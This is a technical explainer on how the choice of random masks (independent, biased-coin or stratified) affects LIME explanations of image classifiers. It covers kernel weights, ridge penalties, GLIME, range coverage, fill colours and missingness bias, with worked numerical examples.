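# How the choice of random masks shapes LIME explanations of images: independent masks and stratified masks

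## How LIME explains an image

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for every class on its list. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue songbird, for which the neural network ResNet50 gives the correct class a probability of 99.49%. That probability doesn't show whether the result depends on the bird's plumage or on something in the background, which anyone relying on the classifier would want to know.

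LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains one prediction at a time (hence "local") and needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs (hence "model-agnostic"), so it works on any program that returns a score, including a neural network. It applies to text and tables as well as images. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the 2016 paper by January 2025.

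LIME hides random parts of the image, records the classifier's score for what remains, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which parts are visible. The model's coefficients are the explanation, and a part receives a large coefficient if the score tends to be high when that part is visible.

### From the image to the scores

The parts are superpixels, connected regions of similar pixels. Single pixels would be far too numerous, and hiding one would change almost nothing. LIME's Python library uses the segmentation algorithm quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and groups the pixels around the areas where these points are densest. The number of superpixels, k, depends on the image and on the algorithm's settings. Rashid and colleagues obtained k = 84 for the photograph of the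 bunting, and a smaller maximum distance between grouped pixels would have given more superpixels. Dividing the image into superpixels limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned images "retro". A list of present and absent regions cannot explain that behaviour, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

A mask x is a list with one entry for each of the k superpixels, 1 if the superpixel stays visible and 0 if LIME hides it. The retained count |x| is the number of ones. To draw each of the n masks, the library in effect tosses a fair coin for every superpixel.

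A classifier needs a complete image, so LIME replaces the hidden superpixels with other content, called the fill. By default, the library paints each hidden superpixel in its own mean colour, but the user can choose a fixed colour such as black. The 2016 paper describes hidden superpixels as greyed out. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduces a variant, LIME-G, that replaces the grey with content from a generative model and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. A superpixel is hidden only to the extent that the fill looks different from the original. A patch of even blue sky, for example, barely changes when painted in its mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, a mathematical study of the method, that if the fill is close to the original pixels, a region can receive a coefficient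 near zero even though the classifier depends on it.

The classifier then scores each of the n masked images, which gives the responses y₁ to yₙ. This step takes most of the computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. Explaining a prediction of a random forest, a classifier that needs much less computation, took under three seconds with 5,000 samples on a laptop.

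### From the scores to the coefficients

LIME is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour near the original image, so masked images that keep more of the original count for more in the fit. The distance between a mask and the unmasked image is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between the mask and a list of k ones. For lists of zeros and ones it reduces to

D(x) = 1 − √(|x|/k),

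which is 0 when everything is visible and grows as the retained count falls. The distance weight is

w(x) = exp(−D(x)² / (2 · 0.25²)),

where 0.25 is the kernel width, the setting that controls how fast the weight drops with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues, and Rashid and colleagues after them, print the formula without the factor 2. The library's code takes a square root of the exponential, which puts the 2 in, and Garreau and Mardaoui's version agrees with the code. Two masks with the same retained count always have the same weight, whichever superpixels they keep.

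The linear model, or surrogate, predicts a response as β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ. The intercept β₀ is the predicted score with everything hidden, and each other coefficient is the amount that one visible superpixel adds. LIME chooses the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β₁xᵢ₁ − … − βₖxᵢₖ)², summed over the n masks.

This is a weighted least-squares problem and it has an exact solution. Let X be the table of masks, one row per mask, with an extra column of ones for the intercept. Let Y be the column of responses, and W the square matrix with the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At the minimum the derivative of the sum with respect to every coefficient is zero, which gives one linear equation per coefficient, XᵀWXβ = XᵀWY. Solving for β yields

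β = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWY.

The matrix XᵀWX depends only on the masks and their weights. The classifier enters through Y alone.

### Three superpixels by hand

Suppose a photograph of a bird has only three superpixels: the head, the body and the sky. Suppose also that the classifier's score for "bird" is additive, meaning each visible superpixel adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is visible. The score is 0.05 with everything hidden. The head adds 0.60, the body adds 0.30 and the sky adds nothing. Three superpixels allow 2³ = 8 masks, few enough to try them all.

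| Head | Body | Sky | Retained count | Distance weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |

LIME has access to the masks and the scores, and has to recover 0.60, 0.30 and 0 from them. Leave the weights aside for a moment and count every mask equally. The entries of XᵀX are then simple counts: there are eight masks, each superpixel is visible in four of them, and each pair of superpixels is visible together in two. The entries of XᵀY are sums of scores: 4.00 over all masks, 3.20 over those that keep the head, 2.60 over those that keep the body and 2.00 over those that keep the sky. The four equations read

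8β₀ + 4β₁ + 4β₂ + 4β₃ = 4.00
4β₀ + 4β₁ + 2β₂ + 2β₃ = 3.20
4β₀ + 2β₁ + 4β₂ + 2β₃ = 2.60
4β₀ + 2β₁ + 2β₂ + 4β₃ = 2.00

Subtracting half of the first equation from each of the others leaves 2β₁ = 1.20, 2β₂ = 0.60 and 2β₃ = 0, so the coefficients are 0.60 for the head, 0.30 for the body and 0 for the sky. Putting these into the first equation gives β₀ = 0.05.

A quicker way to get the head's coefficient is to take the mean score of the four masks with the head visible, 0.80, and subtract the mean score of the four without it, 0.20, which gives 0.60. This works because the body and the sky are visible equally often in both groups, so their contributions cancel.

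Restoring the distance weights changes nothing here because the surrogate already fits all eight scores exactly. The library fits an intercept, but Rashid and colleagues write the solution with only the masks in X and no column of ones, which forces the surrogate to predict a score of zero for the empty mask. With equal weights, that version gives 0.625, 0.325 and 0.025, so the sky receives part of the 0.05 that belongs to no superpixel.

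It also fits a ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the sum of squared errors: λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, with λ = 1. The solution becomes

β = (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹XᵀWY,

where I has ones on its diagonal except for a zero in the intercept's place, because the software that does the fitting leaves the intercept out of the penalty. The extra term guarantees an answer in cases where plain least squares has none. If two superpixels happened to be visible in exactly the same masks, for instance, no data could separate their effects and XᵀWX would have no inverse; ridge regression then splits the effect evenly between them.

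The penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero. With the eight masks above, equally weighted, the head falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the body from 0.30 to 0.20, a loss of a third. With 1,000 equally weighted independent masks, the loss is about 0.4%. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the error term grows with the number of masks and the penalty with the number of superpixels, so with 1,000 masks and around 100 superpixels they set λ to zero in their analysis. Rashid and colleagues also drop the penalty. Because the distance weights are below one, the actual loss is somewhat more than 0.4%, but it remains small with the library's ordinary settings.

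### What the library does by default

According to its documentation, the LIME package explains images using 1,000 masks, a kernel width of 0.25, cosine distance and ridge regression. The source code has the same settings and contains a few details that the documentation doesn't specify.

The first row of the table of masks always represents the unmasked image. The code draws all 1,000 rows at random and then overwrites the first one with ones, so a default run contains 999 random masks. The code measures every distance from the first row and uses the classifier's scores for that row to choose which classes to explain, by default the five with the highest scores. All five explanations use the same masks and the same 1,000 masked images, and only the column Y changes between them.

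The code also keeps every superpixel in the regression unless the user asks for fewer. In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues instead selected a small number of superpixels with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted only those by least squares. For their Inception example, they selected ten superpixels and explained the top three classes, with the rest of the image greyed out.

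Users can view the finished coefficients in two ways. A heatmap colours every superpixel by its coefficient, showing strong and weak regions as well as those that count against the class. Rashid and colleagues note that only the ratios between the coefficients matter for reading it. The library's display function instead outlines the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, five by default. This picture is easier to read, but it is also easier to read too much into, because the function sets no minimum coefficient size by default and outlines five regions even when all the coefficients are tiny and nearly equal. For a warning of this, users can check the R² that the library returns with each explanation, which is the share of the weighted variation in the responses that the surrogate reproduces.

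Most of these settings affect how LIME uses the scores, but the masks determine which scores the regression receives. The bunting's 84 superpixels allow 2⁸⁴ possible masks, about 2 × 10²⁵, of which a default run tries a thousand. The choice of masks hardly matters in the three-superpixel example, because when the score is additive, least squares finds the same coefficients from any set of masks varied enough to tell the superpixels apart.

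In real classifiers, the effect of hiding one superpixel usually depends on which others are hidden. A network may recognise a bird from the head alone or from the body alone, so hiding the head does not lower the score as long as the body is visible. The head's coefficient then depends on how many of the masks that hide the head also hide the body, which is determined by the rule for drawing masks. The library uses independent masks, in which each superpixel is visible with probability one half regardless of the others. The 2016 paper describes a different rule, in which the number of draws is random. Rashid and colleagues propose stratified masks, in which every number of visible superpixels from 0 to k is equally likely. The user is free to choose among these rules for the same image and classifier.

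## How near independent masks come to the original image

LIME is meant to describe how a classifier behaves near one image, so the masked images should resemble that image. With independent masks, the degree of resemblance depends almost entirely on the number of superpixels.

### How many superpixels a mask keeps

Tossing a fair coin for each of k superpixels makes all 2ᵏ masks equally likely. The probability of a retained count m is therefore the share of masks that keep exactly m superpixels:

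P(|x| = m) = C(k, m) / 2ᵏ,

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m superpixels out of k. This is the binomial distribution. Its mean and spread come from adding up the coins. A single entry of the mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. Means add up, and so do the variances of independent entries, which gives the retained count a mean of k/2, a variance of k/4 and a standard deviation of √k/2.

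The number of superpixels that a mask keeps has a standard deviation of √k/2, which is 1/(2√k) as a share of all k superpixels. With a finer segmentation, the share kept therefore varies less around one half.

| Superpixels | Mean retained count | Standard deviation | As a share of k | Masks that keep at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 16% | 1 in 93 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 11% | 1 in 5,000 |
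| 50 | 25 | 3.5 | 7% | 1 in 475 million |
| 84 | 42 | 4.6 | 5% | 1 in 400 trillion |

With 10 superpixels, about 1% of independent masks keep nine or more. With 50, only about two in a billion keep 45 or more. This is because coin tosses make every mask equally likely, and very few masks are close to the original image. Of the masks for 50 superpixels, one hides nothing, 50 hide one superpixel and 1,225 hide two, while about 126 trillion hide exactly 25.

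In a default run with 50 superpixels, about 97% of the random masks keep between 18 and 32 of them. Of the 999 random masks, the one closest to the original image typically keeps about 36 superpixels, or 72%. The indigo bunting image has 84 superpixels, and about 96% of its masks keep between 33 and 51.

### A shell instead of a cloud

The README of the lime package illustrates the method with a two-dimensional picture. A red cross marks the image to explain, and the samples are scattered around it. Those close to the cross appear larger because they have more weight. A dashed line shows the linear model that fits them. Rashid and colleagues draw this picture to show how LIME is supposed to work. They put a second picture beside it, in which the samples form a ring around the cross with almost none inside. They find the first picture accurate only when the number of superpixels is very small.

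Independent masks rarely come near the original image because each superpixel adds a dimension in which a mask can move away from it. When points are scattered around a centre in a plane, some usually land close to the centre. A random mask for 50 superpixels moves away in about 25 dimensions, and almost never in only two or three. If distance is the number of hidden superpixels out of k, the original is at 0, the fully hidden image is at k, and nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around k/2.

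The straight-line distance between a mask and the list of ones is √(k − |x|), the square root of the number of hidden superpixels. A typical independent mask hides about half the superpixels, so it is about 71% (√½) as far from the list of ones as the mask that hides them all. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) measured the distance between pixels instead of masks. On images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the distance from the original to LIME's samples was about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector. Blacking out half of an evenly bright image would give roughly the same distance. Filling the hidden superpixels with colours closer to the original would reduce the pixel distance but would not change the number of superpixels kept.

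The only exception is the unmasked image in the first row of the table. A default run with 50 superpixels therefore has one image at distance zero, then a wide gap before the shell begins.

### Whether the distance weight restores nearness

The distance weight might make up for the scarcity of near images. Whether it does depends on how much the weight varies over the retained counts that actually occur. With the default cosine distance D and kernel width, the weights for 50 superpixels are:

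| Retained count | Share kept | Distance D | Weight in the library | Weight without the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 36% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 64% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth column follows the library's code, which takes the square root, and the last column follows the formula as Rashid and colleagues print it. The R version of lime also takes the square root. Anyone who reimplements LIME from the printed formula therefore gets a steeper kernel than the library's.

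With 50 superpixels, the library gives a mask that keeps 32 of them only about 2.6 times the weight of one that keeps 18. Near the middle of the range, each additional visible superpixel raises the weight by a fraction of about 3.3/k, or 6.6% for k = 50. Multiplying this fraction by the variance of the retained count, k/4, gives the approximate shift in the weighted average, (k/4) × (3.3/k) ≈ 0.8 superpixels. Because k cancels, the shift stays below one superpixel however finely the user segments the image. For k = 50, the weighting raises the average retained count from 25 to about 25.8, or to about 26.5 without the square root. The unmasked image has the largest single weight but contributes only about 0.2% of the total.

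A narrower kernel doesn't solve the problem, because it only reweights the images LIME has already drawn and doesn't add any closer to the original. With a width of 0.05, a mask that keeps 36 of 50 superpixels has a weight of 0.01, and one that keeps 25 has a weight of about 0.00000003. The regression would then have to determine 51 coefficients almost entirely from the original image and a few others.

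If the default weights have so little effect, dropping them should do little harm. In *ULIME*, a thesis at Queen's University in Canada, Ansari tested this on several data sets and classifiers, comparing weights from an unnormalised distance, weights from the normalised distance that LIME uses by default, and a weight of one for every mask. The unnormalised distance gave poor explanations. The default and uniform weights gave similarly good ones, so Ansari proposes omitting the weighting step, which also means the user doesn't have to choose a distance. The result fits the calculation above, since weights between 0.28 and 0.73 around the same centre change the regression little.

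Some software effectively drops the weights without notifying the user. dianna's *Source code for lime_image*, a wrapper around the library, has a default kernel width of 25 instead of 0.25. At a width of 25, even the fully hidden image has a weight of 0.999 under cosine distance.

### Keeping more than half of the superpixels

A more direct way to get images near the original is to keep each of the k superpixels visible independently with a probability p above 1/2. Each mask entry then has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the number of visible superpixels has mean kp and standard deviation √(kp(1 − p)).

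With k = 50 and p = 0.9, the number of retained superpixels has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 2.1. About 97% of the masks keep between 41 and 49 superpixels, a range that masks drawn with p = 1/2 almost never reach. However, a mask that hides at least half the superpixels now turns up only about once in a trillion draws. The masked images are closer to the original, but their retained counts vary less than at p = 1/2, where p(1 − p) is largest. No single value of p covers both near and distant images. Covering both requires varying p from mask to mask or drawing the retained count directly, as stratified masks do.

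At p = 0.9, the biased coin also hides a given superpixel in only about 100 of 1,000 masks and shows it in the other 900, whereas a fair coin hides it in about 500. If the responses scatter equally around the surrogate in both cases, the variance of a coefficient is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so p = 0.9 requires about 2.8 times as many masks as a fair coin for the same precision. The scatter may be smaller near the original image, though, if the classifier behaves more simply there.

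The LIME library has no setting for p. A separate implementation of the method, the package visualime, has one, and its default is 0.5. The visualime documentation describes p as the probability of removing a superpixel, but the code keeps each superpixel with probability p, so setting p to 0.1 hides about nine tenths of the image instead of one tenth.

### GLIME: moving the kernel into the masks

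Tan and colleagues arrive at a biased coin by another route. They set out to explain why LIME's results change from one random seed to the next, and they trace the problem to the weights. Their analysis uses the kernel

w(x) = exp(−(k − |x|)/σ²),

where σ is the kernel width. It comes from the straight-line distance between the masks, whose square is the number of hidden superpixels. At σ = 0.25, 1/σ² is 16, so each additional hidden superpixel multiplies the weight by e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. For an image with 20 superpixels, a mask that hides half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A random mask hides at most one of the 20 with a probability of only about 2 in 100,000, so a run of 1,000 masks will probably contain no random mask with a noticeable weight.

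The weights multiply the squared errors by tiny numbers while the ridge penalty λ stays at 1, so the fit minimizes the total loss by setting all coefficients close to zero. The order of the superpixels then depends on tiny differences that change with the seed. Tan and colleagues conclude that the penalty dominates the fit and that this makes LIME both unstable and uninformative.

The diagnosis is sound for this kernel, but the library uses a different kernel by default. Tan and colleagues used straight-line distance in their experiments and described it as LIME's recommendation for images. With cosine distance, the average weight is about 0.5, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients from 1,000 masks by about 0.8%. Ansari's poor results with an unnormalised distance are consistent with the diagnosis, because straight-line distance grows with the number of superpixels while the kernel width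 stays fixed.

The remedy uses a general fact about weighted averages. Drawing masks from one distribution and weighting them by w has the same target as drawing them in proportion to w times their original probability and weighting them equally. For this kernel, the new distribution is simple. All masks start out equally likely, so the new probability of a mask is proportional to exp(|x|/σ²), which is a product of one factor per superpixel: e^(1/σ²) if the superpixel is visible and 1 if it is hidden. The superpixels are therefore still independent, and each stays visible with probability

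p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. The two regressions are equivalent only if the penalty is also rescaled, by a factor of about a million for 20 superpixels and σ = 0.25. With a fixed penalty, they agree as the number of masks approaches infinity, because the penalty then stops mattering.

The same step would hardly change the masks under the default cosine kernel. They would keep 25.8 of 50 superpixels on average instead of 25, because the default kernel's weights rise only slowly as images get closer to the original.

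#### The sample-size bounds

Tan and colleagues also derive how many masks are enough to bring the coefficients within a distance ε of their limit with probability 1 − δ. For LIME with their kernel, the number is of the order of

ε⁻² k⁹ 2⁸ᵏ e^(8/σ²) log(4k/δ),

and for GLIME-Binomial it is of the order of

ε⁻² k⁵ e^(4/σ²) log(4k/δ).

The paper's claim that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME is based on the factor 2⁸ᵏ. The proof in the appendix gives a smaller bound for LIME, with k⁵, 2⁴ᵏ and e^(4/σ²), but the exponential gap remains. Both methods' bounds give a sufficient number of masks, but neither shows that fewer would fail. For 20 superpixels and σ = 0.25, the factor k⁵e^(4/σ²) in GLIME-Binomial's bound is already about 2 × 10³⁴, while explanations in the experiments were stable with a few hundred masks. The bounds are therefore too loose for the gap between them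 to indicate the gap in practice.

#### The image experiments

Tan and colleagues used one photograph from each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. They explained each image with ten random seeds and compared the 20 superpixels with the largest coefficients. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0.25 for two random selections of 20 out of 50.

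At σ = 0.25, LIME reached an index of only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, which means two runs shared just 11 or 12 of their 20 superpixels. GLIME-Binomial gave stable results with 200 to 400 masks. For one image explained with 16,384 masks and two seeds, Tan and colleagues report an index of 0.38 and an R² of 0.00 for LIME, compared with 1.00 and 0.99 for GLIME-Binomial. Removing the weights from LIME made it considerably more stable at small σ, and removing the penalty helped a little. The unweighted version is closer to the library's default behaviour.

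For each kernel width, the table gives the published Jaccard indices for GLIME-Binomial and the probability p that the width implies.

| Kernel width σ | Probability of keeping a superpixel | Average number hidden out of 50 | Jaccard index, 128 masks | Jaccard index, 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9999999 | 0.000006 | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.9 | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 13 | 0.533 | 0.725 |
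| 5 | 0.510 | 24.5 | 0.493 | 0.661 |

Runs with different seeds agree almost perfectly at σ = 0.25, where the masks hide almost nothing. According to the formula, only about one mask in nine million hides a given superpixel at this width, so a run of 1,000 masks for 50 superpixels would almost certainly contain only copies of the original image. The library's square root halves the exponent, which raises the number of hidden superpixels to about 17 in the entire run, too few to hide each one even once. A regression on identical images cannot rank the superpixels, but a program that sorts tied coefficients will return the same 20 every time. High agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are good at this width.

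The bottom row is the most useful for someone running the library with its default settings, because it keeps each superpixel with a probability near one half, weights the masks equally and uses about as many masks as the default. An index of 0.661 means that two runs share about 16 of their top 20 superpixels.

Tan and colleagues also tested versions that do not hide superpixels. GLIME-Gauss adds normally distributed noise to the image, so it needs no fill and can produce samples as close to the original as the user likes. Its index with 1,024 samples was about 0.91 at every width in the table. However, its coefficients describe how the score responds to small disturbances, not how it responds to the removal of a region.

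In a small study with ten participants in each part, people rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how well the explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding. LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. For incorrect predictions, participants rated how much the explanations helped them understand the error, and LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. If LIME used the same distance setting as in the other experiments, the study compared GLIME with a version of LIME whose coefficients the penalty had pushed towards zero.

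### What nearness costs

Near images are informative only if hiding a few superpixels changes the score, and for a confident classifier it often does not. Take again the network that recognises a bird from either its head or its body. The score is 0.95 if at least one of them is visible and 0.05 if both are hidden. With equally weighted independent masks, the head's coefficient is the mean score with the head visible minus the mean score with it hidden:

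0.95 − (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)) = 0.9(1 − p).

With fair-coin masks (p = 0.5), the head's coefficient is 0.45. At p = 0.9 it is 0.09, and at GLIME-Binomial's p for σ = 0.25 it is about 0.0000001. This last value is correct for images very close to the original, where hiding the head alone makes no difference. But it is indistinguishable from the sky's coefficient of zero, so it is little help to a user who wants to know what the network recognises.

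The smaller coefficients are also harder to estimate. Only masks that hide both the head and the body lower the score, and 1,000 masks include about 250 of these with a fair coin but only about 10 at p = 0.9. The standard error of the head's coefficient is about 3% of its value with a fair coin and about 27% at p = 0.9. Half-hidden images therefore give more precise estimates, as long as the classifier does not give almost all of them the same score.

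## When the responses are too flat to fit

LIME's regression explains differences between scores. If the classifier gives almost every masked image the same score, the regression has hardly anything to explain, and the coefficients shrink towards one another. The user still gets a heatmap and a ranking of regions, but the ranking may have little to do with what the classifier recognises.

### What happens to the coefficients

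In the extreme case, every response is the same, say 0.90. The library's surrogate has an intercept, so it fits these responses perfectly with β₀ = 0.90 and a coefficient of zero for every superpixel. Rashid and colleagues write the regression without an intercept, so the coefficients of the visible superpixels have to add up to 0.90. For equally weighted independent masks, the best fit gives every superpixel the same coefficient, 2 × 0.90/(k + 1), or 0.018 for k = 100.

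Real responses vary at least a little, and their variance limits the size of the coefficients. Each mask entry has variance 1/4, so with many equally weighted independent masks, a superpixel with coefficient βⱼ accounts for βⱼ²/4 of the variance of the responses. All superpixels together cannot account for more than the total:

β₁² + … + βₖ² ≤ 4 · Var(Y).

If the responses have a standard deviation of 0.01, no coefficient can exceed 0.02, even if hiding the whole object would lower the score from 0.99 to 0.

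When the responses are flat, the data never include the change from recognised to unrecognised. The regression can only identify the regions that move the score by a hundredth, and these need not be the regions required for the classifier to recognise the object. If the score were additive, small coefficients could still have the right ratios. Least squares would recover those ratios as well from a spread of 0.01 as from a spread of 0.9, because a classifier normally returns the same score for the same image.

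A high R² does not rule out flat responses, because R² does not measure how much the responses vary. The documentation of ELI5, a Python package with its own version of LIME, warns that a good fit may only mean the generated data are "too easy and uniform".

Rashid and colleagues measure the spread itself with the range coverage:

RC(Y) = (Q₉₉(Y) − Q₁(Y)) / f(ξ),

where Q₁ and Q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the responses and f(ξ) is the score of the unmasked image ξ. If the original scores 0.99 and the two percentiles are 0.93 and 0.98, the range coverage is 0.05. A value near 1 means that the responses extend over most of the range from zero to the original score. The value can exceed 1, because some masked images may score higher than the original.

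Using percentiles keeps a few unusual masks from dominating the measure, but the ten highest and ten lowest of 1,000 responses then hardly count. Range coverage also doesn't distinguish flat responses near the original score from those near zero, and the two cases need different remedies.

### A classifier that needs 70 of 100 superpixels

Consider an image with 100 superpixels and a classifier that recognises the object only when at least 70 of them are visible, whichever they are. The score is then 0.95, and otherwise it is 0.05. The probability that an independent mask keeps enough superpixels is

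Σ C(100, m) / 2¹⁰⁰, summed from m = 70 to 100, ≈ 0.000039,

or about 4 in 100,000. The 999 random masks of a default run contain 0.04 successes on average, and about 96% of runs contain none. The only image with a score of 0.95 is then the unmasked one in the first row, and the range coverage is zero.

That single row produces coefficients that average about 0.003 under the library's default weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. They vary because some superpixels happen to be visible together slightly more often than others in any finite set of masks. The library's display function would outline the five superpixels with the largest coefficients, roughly 0.005 each, although all superpixels matter equally to this classifier.

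A second classifier might also need at least 70 visible superpixels, including the bird's head. If no randomly drawn mask leaves that many visible, it returns the same 1,000 responses as the first classifier, so LIME returns the same explanation for both. No choice of kernel width or penalty would reveal the difference between the classifiers, because the two sets of responses are identical.

Drawing more independent masks is impractical here, since 100 successes would take about 2.5 million of them. Changing the mask distribution solves the problem. If each superpixel stays visible with probability 0.7, about 55% of the masks succeed. For the second classifier, an equally weighted regression then gives the head a coefficient of about 0.5 and every other superpixel about 0.055. With a probability of 0.9, practically every mask keeps at least 70 superpixels, and the first classifier's responses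 are flat again, but at the high end. Stratified masks remove the need to guess the right probability. Of their 101 equally likely retained counts, 31 are at least 70, so about 307 of 1,000 masks succeed, though the weights determine how much these masks contribute to the fit.

The number of superpixels matters as much as the classifier. The table shows other segmentations under the same rule, that 70% of the superpixels must be visible.

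| Superpixels | Needed | Masks that succeed | Average successes in 999 masks | Range coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 in 6 | 172 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 14 | 1 in 17 | 58 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 35 | 1 in 300 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 70 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 200 | 140 | 1 in 130 million | 0.000008 | 0 |

With 50 superpixels, a typical run contains about three successes, but the range coverage is zero because all of them lie above the 99th percentile. Real classifiers have no such sharp threshold, but Rashid and colleagues saw the responses flatten in the same way when they divided a photograph of a hyena into more superpixels.

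### Two other causes of a poor fit

Responses can cover the whole range and still lead to a poor explanation if there are too few masks for the number of coefficients. In the three-superpixel example, the additive bird's head adds 0.60 and its body adds 0.30 to a score of 0.05. Suppose LIME tries only three masks: everything visible (0.95), only the sky hidden (0.95), and only the sky visible (0.05). These scores show that the sky adds nothing and that the head and body together add 0.90, but not how to divide the 0.90 between them. Ridge regression with a very small penalty would give each 0.45.

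Using more masks than coefficients removes this ambiguity but leaves random error. With n equally weighted independent masks and k coefficients, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 2s/√(n − k), where s is the standard deviation of the responses around the surrogate. Muppet, an explanation library from Euranova, divides an image into 100 segments and draws 500 masks by default, or five per coefficient. If s is 0.2, the standard error is 0.02, so a superpixel's coefficient must be about 0.04 to stand out from the random error. With 1,000 masks, the standard error falls to 0.013.

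R² is again a poor warning of this problem. Even if the responses were pure noise, a fit with 100 superpixels would have an average R² of about 0.20 with 500 masks and about 0.10 with 1,000. Solving the problem requires more masks or fewer superpixels, not a different mask distribution.

The third cause is a score that depends on combinations of regions. Suppose a classifier gives 0.95 if the head and the body are both visible and 0.05 otherwise. These two superpixels have only four combinations, and LIME can try each hundreds of times. With equal weights, both coefficients are 0.45 and R² is 0.67, however many masks LIME draws. A classifier that gives 0.95 if either part is visible gets the same coefficients and R². The intercept is different, −0.175 when both parts are necessary and 0.275 when one is enough, but the heatmap doesn't show the intercept.

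Responses also flatten when many regions are necessary at once. For a classifier that needs all of m particular superpixels, independent masks give an R² of m/(2ᵐ − 1). With m = 8, only one mask in 256 keeps all eight, so R² is 0.03 and each of the eight coefficients is 0.007. If each superpixel instead stays visible with probability 0.9, 43% of the masks keep all eight, and R² rises to 0.67 and each coefficient to 0.43. Changing the mask distribution can therefore make a combination look more additive over the masks drawn, but the surrogate still cannot represent that all eight superpixels are necessary.

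A range coverage near zero suggests that the responses are flat. If coverage is high, repeating the explanation with more masks and different seeds can show whether there were too few masks, in which case the runs should begin to agree. If the runs agree but R² stays low, the score probably depends on combinations of image regions.

### Why the fill matters: the indigo bunting

The same masks can give flat responses with one fill and varied responses with another. Rashid and colleagues show this with ResNet50 and the 84 superpixels of the indigo bunting image. When they paint the hidden superpixels black, the scores cover the whole range. With the library's default fill, the mean colour of each superpixel, most of the scores bunch at the top.

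Filling a superpixel with its mean colour removes its texture but keeps much of its colour and outline, while filling it with black removes the colour as well. A bunting with half of its superpixels filled with their mean colours still has a blue body in the shape of a bird, and the responses suggest that this is usually enough for ResNet50.

When the responses are flat because the scores stay high, changing the mask distribution can help if hiding more of the image eventually lowers the score. Scoring the image once with every superpixel hidden is a quick way to check this. If that score is still close to the original, the fill leaves too much of the object in place, and a new rule for drawing masks is unlikely to help.

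Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, propose distorting regions with noise, blur or a change of contrast instead of filling them with the mean colour, because mean-colour images look unlike real photographs. They acknowledge that a stronger distortion hides more of the region's content but takes the image further from natural images. A weak blur may therefore look realistic and still leave the responses flat.

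### How classifiers react to missing regions

Black shapes can lower the score by themselves, so the wide spread under black fill doesn't make black the better choice. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by removing square patches one after another from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the image and needs a value at every position, so they blacked the patches out. A vision transformer turns each patch into a separate token, so they could leave out the tokens of the missing patches.

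ResNet-50 soon changed its prediction, even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible. It predicted classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton, which resemble the pattern of black squares more than the photograph. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

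They then ran LIME with 1,000 masks per image and eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches under two different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would, and removing LIME's top-ranked patches changed the network's prediction no faster than removing random ones. For ViT-S, the explanations agree perfectly across colours because the masked tokens are left out, so no colour enters the calculation. The removal test is better evidence for ViT-S, since removing patches in the order LIME ranked them for that network changed its prediction faster than following a random ranking or one made for ResNet-50.

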